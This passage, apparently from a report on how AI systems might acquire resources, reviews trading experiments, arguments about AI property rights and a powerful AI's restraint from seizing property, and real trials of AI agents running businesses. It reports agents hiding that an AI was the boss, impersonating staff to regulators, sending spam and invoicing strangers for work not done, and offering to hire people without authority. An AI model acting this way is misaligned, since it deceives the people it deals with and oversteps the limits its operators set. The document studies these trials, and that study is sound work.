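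A contract helps but can't cover everything. In the 1980s Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of incomplete contracts on this fact. If the parties cannot describe every possible future in terms a court could enforce, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open, and that is usually the owner. The contract for the cooling plant may specify a water temperature but not what happens if a drought makes the local river too low to draw from. Before signing, a sensible buyer would want to know how the manufacturer behaved the last time something went wrong and what it would lose by behaving badly this time.

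A buyer answering these questions needs rule-level knowledge, and usually some mind-level knowledge too. In the theory, this need depends more on how unusual and long-lasting a purchase is than on its size. A single unusual cooling plant has no listed price, even though a thousand standard servers may have one. In practice, very large purchases tend to be unusual too, because few sellers can supply them and someone may have to build new capacity, as data centre builders find.

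The theory also doesn't require the machine that uses the cooling plant to know any of this. The firm, as Coase describes it, is one way to divide up the knowledge. An engineer can run a cooling plant without ever meeting the person who negotiated its price.

### Random bidders

Economists have also tested how little traders need to know, using experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, describes his method. Smith privately told each buyer the most she could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller the least he could accept. They then traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce offers at any time, and anyone can accept the best quote from the other side. Most major financial exchanges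 use some version of these rules. Traders earned the difference between their private limit and the price at which they traded. Within a few rounds, prices settled close to the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will sell, although nobody knew anyone else's limit.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, wanted to know how much of this success was due to the traders' intelligence. They ran five markets with people, then replaced the people with programs that named prices at random. One version could name any price up to a fixed maximum. The other obeyed what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, under which a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to her and a seller never asked for less than his cost. Neither version had a memory or was designed to seek profit. Ladley (2012), in *Zero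 intelligence in economics and finance*, explains that when traders have no strategy, the results show what the market's rules do by themselves.

Allocative efficiency is the total gain from the trades that took place divided by the largest total gain possible. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 4, 6 and 9. The largest possible gain is (10 + 8) − (4 + 6) = 8, which happens when the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 4 and 6, and any other set of trades produces less.

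| Who trades | Total gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers at 10 and 8 with sellers at 4 and 6 | 8 | 100% |
| Buyer at 10 with seller at 9, buyer at 8 with seller at 4 | 5 | 62.5% |
| All three buyers with all three sellers, in any pairing | 4 | 50% |

The unconstrained programs produced prices that looked like random noise. With the constraint, efficiency rose to nearly 100 per cent, about as high as with human traders. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

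The example shows how the constraint can have such a large effect. It rules out five of the six pairings in the last row of the table, because the buyer at 5 can buy only from the seller at 4, and the seller at 9 can sell only to the buyer at 10. The sixth pairing and the second row are still possible, but both need the buyer at 10 to trade with the seller at 9, which is unlikely. Suppose no seller may ask for more than 12. The buyer at 10 bids at random between 0 and 10, and the seller at 9 asks at random between 9 and 12, so a bid is high enough to meet an ask only about 1.7 per cent of the time. If the seller at 4 asks at random between 4 and 12, this happens 22.5 per cent of the time, so the seller at 4 will usually sell to the buyer at 10 first.

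This is the best experimental evidence that a trader needs no model of people, and economists have criticized it on several grounds. In 1997 the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed mathematically that the random bidders' prices approached equilibrium only because of the particular supply and demand curves in Gode and Sunder's markets. With other curves, including ordinary ones that Smith had used, prices settled away from equilibrium or didn't settle at all.

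Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that prices do not converge even in the original markets. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random bidders and 1.70 for people. They compare the random bidders' market to a grain exchange where the first buyer of the morning pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and the third pays $736, and the same thing happens the next day.

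Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the constraint. A real budget stops a buyer from spending more money than she has, but Gode and Sunder's constraint stopped her from spending more than the unit was worth to her. To enforce that rule, a market would have to question buyers about their tastes, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. Gjerstad and Shachat call the rule individual rationality, meaning that a trader accepts only trades that do not make it worse off. In their view, Gode and Sunder built part of the traders' intelligence into the programs and then credited it to the market.

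This objection matters less than it seems to for the question of human models, because a trader that never overpays has to know what a unit is worth to itself but nothing about the other traders. In the experiments, however, the experimenters supplied that value. The pi system would have to work out for itself how many dollars an hour of calculation was worth, which depends on either what customers will pay for digits or what its operators will let it spend. If the operators give it a spending limit, they are supplying the value, as the experimenters did.

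The result also depends on one of the auction's rules. Every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, according to an account of the design in a student research archive kept by the Computing Research Association. The random bidders then drew new prices, so an unlucky draw did no lasting harm. Li Calzi and Pellizzari (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, removed this rule and found that individual rationality was no longer enough for an efficient market. Learning then improved efficiency sharply, although it had slightly reduced it under the original rule. The double auction was still more efficient than the other sequential trading rules they tried.

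Many economists accept a version of Gode and Sunder's conclusion despite these objections. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that market outcomes depend mostly on market structure, and that the rules will matter even more when the traders are software with obscure objectives. This still seems right for a carefully designed auction with well-behaved bidders, but it applies less well to a system that has to trade wherever it can find a seller.

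### Simple programs against people

Cliff's answer to the random bidders was a slightly more intelligent program he called Zero-Intelligence-Plus, or ZIP. A ZIP seller with a cost of $2.00 and a profit margin of 10 per cent asks for $2.20. It raises its margin if other trades go through at higher prices, and lowers it if it seems to be pricing itself out of the market. These adjustments were enough to reach equilibrium in the markets where random bidding had failed.

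Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut independently designed a program that records which quotes other traders accepted. From these records it estimates the chance that someone will accept each possible price, and it picks the price with the highest expected profit. For example, a buyer that values a unit at 10 might estimate that bids of 6, 7 and 9 succeed 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time. The expected profits are 1.2, 1.8 and 0.9, so it bids 7. Like the pi system's table of failed orders, these estimates are a human model only in the strict sense.

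Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001), in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, put programs of both kinds into markets with people for the first time. They ran six sessions, each with equal numbers of people and programs. The programs did better in all six, as Foresight reports. Their average surplus was 10,381, about 41 per cent more than the people's 7,358. The programs averaged 102.6 per cent of the profit they would have made if every trade had been at the equilibrium price, and the people averaged 87.6 per cent. A trader can exceed 100 per cent by profiting from other traders' mistakes. The markets stayed far from equilibrium, which had not happened when only people or only programs traded.

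De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, repeated the experiment in nine sessions, each with six people and six programs. Every session had ten three-minute rounds, and the equilibrium price jumped after every second round, so traders had to notice the change and adapt. On average, the programs earned 20 per cent more than the people. The advantage was 9 per cent for ZIP, 23 per cent for a descendant of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's program and 27 per cent for a newer design called Adaptive Aggressive.

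One human seller noticed that the other sellers were undercutting each other early in each round. He decided to wait until the programs had sold their stock, when the remaining sellers could charge more. The plan was good and based on a correct idea of what the other traders were doing, but he lost money because none of the other human sellers waited, and the best buyers had gone by the time he began to sell.

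These results don't show that ignorance of people is an advantage, because the human traders had no professional experience of electronic trading and the programs were much faster. De Luca and Cliff pointed out that slowing the programs to human speed would show how much of the programs' advantage came from speed, and they later tried this with colleagues.

In earlier experiments, traders received all their orders at the start of each round, which produced a rush that suited the programs. When the orders arrived gradually instead, people earned more than the programs, even though the programs could still act about once a second. Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, in *Too Fast Too Furious*, then kept the gradual orders and varied the programs' speed. In four sessions, the Adaptive Aggressive programs could act every ten seconds and earned slightly less than the people. In three others, they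 could act every tenth of a second and earned about 3 per cent more. The fast programs were not significantly more efficient than the slow ones, but the people's efficiency fell from 96 per cent to 91 per cent when the programs were fast, perhaps because quotes flickering on and off the screen confused them. Speed therefore explains some of the programs' advantage, but the rush at the start of each round may have mattered more. Seven sessions are too few to settle how much each contributed.

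*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's auction with large language models, which know a great deal about people because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded for five rounds, and each market was run ten times with different random seeds. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, reached an average efficiency of 91 per cent by the last round. The full-sized GPT-5.4 reached between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the round. Its traders kept improving their quotes one cent at a time and often failed to close a deal before the round ended.

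Struski and colleagues did not put random bidders in the same market, so we can't conclude that the models traded worse than random bidders would have. Their auction also kept unaccepted quotes in place, and Li Calzi and Pellizzari's result suggests that random bidders might have struggled there too. But the experiment does show that a trader can know a lot about people and still miss a third or more of the available gains.

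### What the experimenters supplied

A market can be efficient even when some of its traders gain little. In the earlier example, the buyer at 10 might pay the seller at 4 either 9.90 or 4.10. Efficiency is the same at both prices, but the buyer gains 0.10 in the first case and 5.90 in the second. So Gode and Sunder's random bidders could together create nearly all the available gains without any particular bidder getting a good share. Foresight notes that profits were distributed differently among random bidders than among people, even when the two groups' efficiency was almost identical.

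Knowledge of the other side may help a trader most by increasing its share of the gains. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated neighbours selling electricity to each other. The language models acting as sellers increasingly exploited what buyers could rationally be expected to do if they didn't get a deal. Prices rose above equilibrium, and the sellers took a growing share of the gains, which had not stabilised when the experiment ended. For a system trying to accumulate resources, this share would matter much more than the market's efficiency.

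The human-against-program experiments come closer to measuring an individual's success because they compare profits, but they didn't let traders accumulate wealth. In the traditional design, the experimenters took back all unused money and stock at the end of each round and gave everyone a fresh supply. Doing well in the first round therefore didn't give a program more to trade with in the second. Acquiring resources at scale depends on reinvesting gains, for example by using one year's profits to buy machines for the next.

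The experimenters also did the work that would be hardest for a system with only signal-level knowledge. They chose the goods, made every unit identical, admitted the traders, wrote the rules and ensured that every accepted bid led to a completed trade. The programs therefore never faced defective goods, failed payments or anyone like the fraud reviewer who might close the pi system's account. They had to decide little more than what price to announce and when.

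No trader was large enough to provoke an organised response, either. In Struski and colleagues' market, each trader could buy or sell one unit per round. Some evidence suggests that people behave differently when they know they are dealing with programs. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), in *Software Agents and Market (In)Efficiency*, found that markets containing programs were more efficient when the human traders knew about them. But those traders could only change their bids. They couldn't call a regulator, refuse to deal with programs, or pass a law against them.

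Smith's auction also exists outside the laboratory, and an AI with access to an exchange could trade electricity or copper futures much as a program did in these experiments. It would need an account, money to start with and a legal system that made the other side pay. The law professor Jonathan Barnett, quoted by Copyhype, calls secure enforcement of property and contracts a necessary condition for an economy that relies on price signals. So Hayek's economy of knowledge depends on people who know and enforce the rules, even if most buyers hardly think about the rules.

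### Whether a powerful AI would keep to the rules

A sufficiently powerful AI might not have to respect anyone's property, and could then ignore both the rules and the people behind them. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) argues that it would usually have good reason to follow the rules anyway. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes letting AI systems with persistent goals earn wages and own property, so that they would lose something if the property system collapsed.

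Assadi begins with Alaska, whose total wealth outside federal property is about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they could easily win the resulting war. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own stop investing and working, so there is soon less to buy, even for those who took the property. His historical example is Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and tried to abolish money. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

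Assadi applies the same reasoning to a world with many AI systems of different abilities. They would need a way to settle who controls which machines, and they would inherit ours. If the strongest systems seized everything that humans owned, the weaker ones would have reason to fear for their own property. To replace the inherited system with a better one, they would all have to agree on it. Assadi doubts that superior intelligence would make this easy, because even perfectly rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to commit to keeping a promise. These problems are similar to the ones that make the cooling plant so hard to buy.

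Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes so powerful that it has nobody left to coordinate with. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more hardware, at 5 to 10 per cent. A reader who thinks it much more likely has reason to give his argument less weight.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, raised a different problem. Property rights are useful because they let productive parties work together and invest. If humans eventually produced nothing of value, AI systems could agree to take property only from those who do no useful work, and a productive AI would have no reason to think it was next. Assadi replied that every AI might become obsolete one day, so none would want a rule that let others take everything from the useless. Filan pointed out that upgrading an old AI may be much easier than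 upgrading an old human. Assadi's reply is convincing only if AI systems expect to fall behind and cannot count on being upgraded, and nobody knows whether either will be true.

An AI would currently have difficulty using the property system in its own name. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations already have, including the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They argue that under current law, humans and AI systems are likely to find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Small, repeated trades could give both sides a reason to keep the peace, but an AI can make such trades for itself only if the law recognizes its contracts. Until then, it needs a person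 or company to sign for it, and either the AI or someone acting for it would have to know this.

If Assadi is right, even an AI that could overpower everyone would often buy resources, and rule-level knowledge would remain useful to it at any scale. Its restraint would also depend on that knowledge, as the AI in his argument refrains from theft because it understands what property does for the economy and can predict how other owners would react if it broke the rules. Most of those owners might be AI systems, so it might not need a detailed model of people, but it would need some idea of what an owner is.

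This is a problem for domain restriction. A pi system with only signal-level knowledge might pay for its servers for years because payment was the most reliable way it had found to make them available. It would be following the rules of property in the way Hayek described, without understanding them. If it then found a software error that made servers available for free, it would have no reason to prefer paying. It wouldn't know that it was stealing, or that the provider would try to find whoever had done it.

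## AI agents that run businesses

In laboratory markets, the experimenters supplied most of what a shopkeeper has to arrange for herself. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems on practical jobs, have let language models try to make money from real people. These models act as agents, which means they can work for days at a time with tools such as email and a web browser.

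### A shop in an office lunchroom

Claudius, a modified version of Anthropic's model Claude, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The first phase lasted a month, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

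Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, for which the company switched to newer models, added tools and rewrote the instructions. Losing weeks became rare, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. The business was still tiny. According to one internal message, revenue was $2,649, against a quarterly target of $15,000. Claudius also could not make payments, so a person checked every purchase.

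Anthropic says that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Later, it had to look up both before replying, which made its prices higher and its delivery dates later but more realistic. A new inventory system also showed Claudius the cost of each item, so it was less likely to sell at a loss by mistake.

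Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds, which lose the shop the whole price, where discounts lose only part of it. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

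Employees kept testing both agents. One employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen above $0.65, or receive it if the price had fallen. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. American law has banned futures contracts on onions since 1958, and Cash cancelled the plan when another employee pointed this out.

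On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, but nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

One incident began as a vote on what to call the new manager. An employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in one part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes, mistook the vote on a name for an election, and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Cash.

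We can sort these failures by the kind of knowledge that would have prevented them:

| Failure | Missing or unused knowledge | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Selling stock below cost by mistake | Signal: what the item cost | Software that keeps the cost in view |
| Quoting low prices and early delivery | Signal: suppliers' prices and delivery times | A compulsory check before replying |
| Agreeing to the onion contract | Rule: the law on futures | An employee who knew the law |
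| Offering $10 an hour | Rule: the minimum wage and its own authority | An employee who objected |
| Giving discounts under pressure | Mind: which customers were bluffing | Firmer instructions, and customers who got bored |
| Announcing the wrong chief executive | Mind: why someone might invent votes | Overseers who reversed the decision |

The discounts are the most doubtful entry, since Claudius may have known perfectly well that a customer was bluffing and given in anyway.

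None of the remedies in the table gave Claudius a better understanding of people. The first two supplied signal-level knowledge and made sure Claudius used it, and they probably did much to make the shop profitable. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Conditions were also unusually forgiving, because the customers worked in the building and overseers could undo a disaster.

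### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. One was Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and hired staff after phone interviews. But Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so they did not have to trust Luna to pay them.

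After about four months, Luna had sold 800 products for roughly $25,000, AI computing alone had cost about $26,000, and just under $62,000 of the budget was left, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The true loss was probably larger than the $38,000 missing from the budget, because somebody else apparently paid some of the bills. Rent was about $7,500 a month, and Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock in the early weeks, according to Good Morning America. Four months of rent, the stock and the computing add up to about $71,000 before wages, but the budget and sales account for only about $63,000 of spending.

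Luna made several kinds of mistakes. It planned a shop without price tags, where customers would phone it to ask what each item cost, which suggests a poor understanding of how shoppers behave. The staff ignored this and labelled the goods. Luna also priced a book at $48 although the publisher's label listed it at $25, and it had failed to get a permit for the shop's sign and awning. Getting the permit required knowing the rules, or at least persisting with the office that applies them.

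But Luna could reason about what people would think. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it chose not to tell applicants that their boss would be an AI because it judged that they would be less likely to take the job if they knew. It could also describe its commercial problem. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's thirteenth day, argues that novelty brings customers in once and that quality has to bring them back. Andon Labs' co-founder Axel Backlund said that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately, but that turning a profit might take something more strategic.

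The second business was a café in Stockholm, run on a budget of $21,000 by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini model. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and recruited baristas online.

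Mona handled institutions better than physical objects. It got through the paperwork, then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of the 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late for the café to serve sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed a limited context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account, whereas an ordinary stock-keeping program would have kept a record of it.

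Mona obtained permits, but it handled the paperwork badly. Its application for outdoor seating included an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, which wasted police officers' time, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators within two weeks of the cafe's opening. Mona evidently knew that officials would prefer to hear from a person, but it either didn't foresee how they would react to the deception or gave their reaction little weight.

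By 12 May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup. In November it still wasn't profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as customers spent. Some customers told Euronews (2026) that they came to see an AI manager, so even these sales may overstate what the agent could earn as an ordinary café owner.

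Andon Labs provided by far the largest sum that either agent obtained. It gave Luna the use of $100,000, a shop and two full-time workers because it wanted to find out what an AI would do with them. Luna's computing continued for months although the shop's sales didn't cover the computing bill. Supply by people who benefit from the system, one of the four ways to get resources, worked much better than trade and required only that Luna be interesting.

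### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest trial is Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could create other agents to help. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

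| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses total $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

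The rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) shaped these results. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They could not use human help, although Astra asked for it 21 times. They also could not do cold outreach, which means contacting strangers who had not approached them first.

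The ban on cold outreach matters most here. A new business with no reputation often finds its first customers by working out who might need its product and writing to them, and knowing what particular people want would help a great deal with that. Because of the ban, the agents had to wait for customers to find them, and all twelve sales came through Google's advertising system. An advertiser can learn a lot from numbers alone, by spending more on the searches that lead to sales and cutting the rest. MMM-Bench therefore provides little evidence of how well these models could sell to someone they had chosen.

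The advertising figures allow a rough estimate of how much more Fable might have earned with a better understanding of customers. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into sales, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at 4 per cent. At Fable's average price of $63, those sales would have brought in about $1,640. Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 in total on revenue of $698, so they spent about $1,710. Matching the human rate would have removed nearly all of the loss but not made a profit, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to deliver.

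The businesses behind that average did very differently, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the result for each one. Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs, which printed orders of service for the bereaved, took $338 from two customers but lost $503, the most of any business. Its Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy reports for builders' permit applications, took slightly less money from four customers and lost only $134. Identifying two groups of people who urgently needed a document took some knowledge of society, but Fable paid too much to reach the bereaved.

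Removing the ban on outreach may not help much. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The models sent 2,797 spam emails and made no revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an internet forum and emailed them so aggressively that one complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid.

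Some of the models' behaviour is hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge of any kind. For example, almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The blocked email accounts are more informative, because they show that providers acted against an agent when it had only $300. If an agent's method annoys enough people, the amount it has acquired is a poor guide to when they will respond.

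In an earlier trial by the same company, GPT 5.6 Sol took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. It made several legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the app finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

### When customers are part of the program

The same kind of model can appear excellent at running a business in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, paying $2 a day for the site. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that sold nothing in MMM-Bench, led with an average final bank balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

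The benchmark is hard because suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change a deal after making it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. But there are always customers. How much they buy depends on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week, and an agent could learn this relationship from its own sales records. In MMM-Bench, the agents first had to find out whether anybody wanted what they sold, and in 77 hours they made very few sales to learn from.

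A simulated vending machine therefore demands mostly signal-level knowledge on the selling side. Buying is harder because the agent bargains with suppliers by email. Andon Labs found that the best models get good prices either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Finding a better supplier may need much less insight into what anyone is thinking, since the agent only has to compare quotes and leave. An agent can replace some knowledge of people with patience and a long list of alternatives, provided that alternatives exist. (The score also leaves out what it costs to run the model, which was larger than the shop's whole revenue at Andon Market.)

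### Agents that bargain with each other

If more buyers and sellers use AI agents, an agent may be able to trade without dealing directly with people. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 with 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then advertised the goods, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

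The agents needed to know what their owners wanted, and they learned most of this from the interviews. One agent correctly inferred its owner's taste but didn't know what he already owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he had.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it randomly gave some people the smaller model Haiku 4.5 and others the stronger Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 to the same buyer who paid $38 for it when Haiku was the seller. People rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Instructing an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

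This supports the idea from the auction experiments that skill affects a trader's share of the gains more than it affects whether trade happens. It also suggests that an agent could take a larger share for some time without provoking a response, because the losers may not notice. But Opus and Haiku both know a great deal about people. Opus might have done better because it predicted the other side's limits more accurately, or because it kept better track of several offers. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

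### Why these failures are hard to interpret

All these models learned from human writing, which includes contracts, business advice and novels about swindlers. If an agent with this knowledge loses money, the knowledge was not enough for it to succeed. We can't conclude that the knowledge was necessary, because no trial included an agent without it. We also don't know whether an agent without it, but with the same price checks, would have earned the modest profits at Anthropic's office.

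Not every failure came from knowing too little about people. A single fact, the 1958 law, was enough to stop the onion contract. Claude had probably read about this law, which is a well-known oddity, so the problem may have been that nothing prompted it to check.

Eagerness to please is a different defect. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent like this could predict exactly how a customer would exploit it and still say yes. Some models in MMM-Bench refused certain tasks, which can also cost a business money. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Fable would not enter a false date of birth on a form, though Neon twice invented one. Knowing more about people would not have changed Fable's refusal.

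Weak memory explains many of the café's mistakes, but it can be hard to tell apart from the other causes. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

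The quick change after the reminder suggests that Luna had forgotten. But the reminder also hinted at what Luna's owners wanted, and a model that tends to do what its owners want would respond to that hint. Luna may also have misjudged the worker. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes someone who seemed to be testing how much the AI would tolerate, and who bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. A human manager might have recognised this behaviour within a week.

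Few businesses would make a profit within 77 hours of opening. MMM-Bench also ranks AI models only against each other, and people with the same $1,000, rules and deadline might have lost money too. The shop and the café have had much longer, so their losses are better evidence of poor management, though both had high fixed costs and each was a single business.

Social knowledge may even have caused some of the trouble. Claudius could fall for the invented votes only because it understood what a vote was. Customers can't persuade a coin-operated vending machine to give them a discount, and it makes money without representing anyone's beliefs. Its owner supplies the knowledge of people by deciding where to put it and what to stock. This works well for selling crisps, but the machine can't negotiate for a better site.

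These trials do not compare equally capable agents with and without knowledge of people, a comparison also missing from the debate about human models. In such a comparison, both agents would have to run the same businesses with the same memory, tools and budget, for long enough to learn from their sales. They would also have to be equally willing to refuse a customer, since otherwise the more stubborn one might win for that reason alone. Researchers have methods for removing knowledge from a model, but an agent that had lost its knowledge of people might be unable to write an email to a supplier. It could then fail because of poor language instead of poor understanding of people.

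To avoid this, both agents could trade through forms and numbers, with no conversation. That would test signal-level knowledge fairly but remove most of the bargaining in which mind-level knowledge might help. A more useful experiment would test each agent twice, once alone and once with an employee who answered letters, dealt with officials and explained the law. If the ignorant agent failed alone but matched the other when it had an employee, its ignorance would limit it only until someone agreed to work for it.

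## How data centres obtain land, power and chips

None of these agents had a budget above $100,000. A large AI data centre costs billions of dollars, and its owner needs so much land, electricity and equipment that people outside the deal notice. Microsoft's data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a useful case because its contracts, power lines and construction left a long public record. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI data centres, estimates that the first building cost $14 billion and has as much computing power as 446,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 processors. Its computers draw 369 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the whole site to reach 2,263 megawatts and a cost of $85.7 billion in 2028.

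In a presentation to residents of a neighbouring village, Microsoft (2025) divided a data centre project into six steps: finding a site, acquiring the land, going through local planning and permitting, preparing the land, designing and building the data centre, and operating it. An AI that knew only engineering would be best at the design work, which is part of the fifth step.

People did the planning and the work of obtaining land, power and chips for these data centres, so the record can show what they knew and who knew it, but not whether a system with less knowledge could have obtained the same resources.

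### Whose name goes on the contract

An AI system can't own land or sign a contract for itself, which is why Salib and Goldstein want to change the law. At Mount Pleasant, the buyer was Microsoft Corporation, which agreed in 2023 to buy 315 acres from the village for $50,085,000, or $159,000 an acre, according to Racine County's fact sheet *Microsoft Data Center Campus*. Even if an AI had chosen the site and drafted the whole contract, Microsoft would still have been the buyer and the party the village could sue.

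The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could get around this by setting up a limited liability company, binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdrawing, which would leave the company with no members. Even this arrangement starts with a person's signature. The company would also have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a corporate customer's main owners and somebody who controls it. Signing up for a cloud account is easier, but the payment card usually comes from a bank that has already checked its holder's identity.

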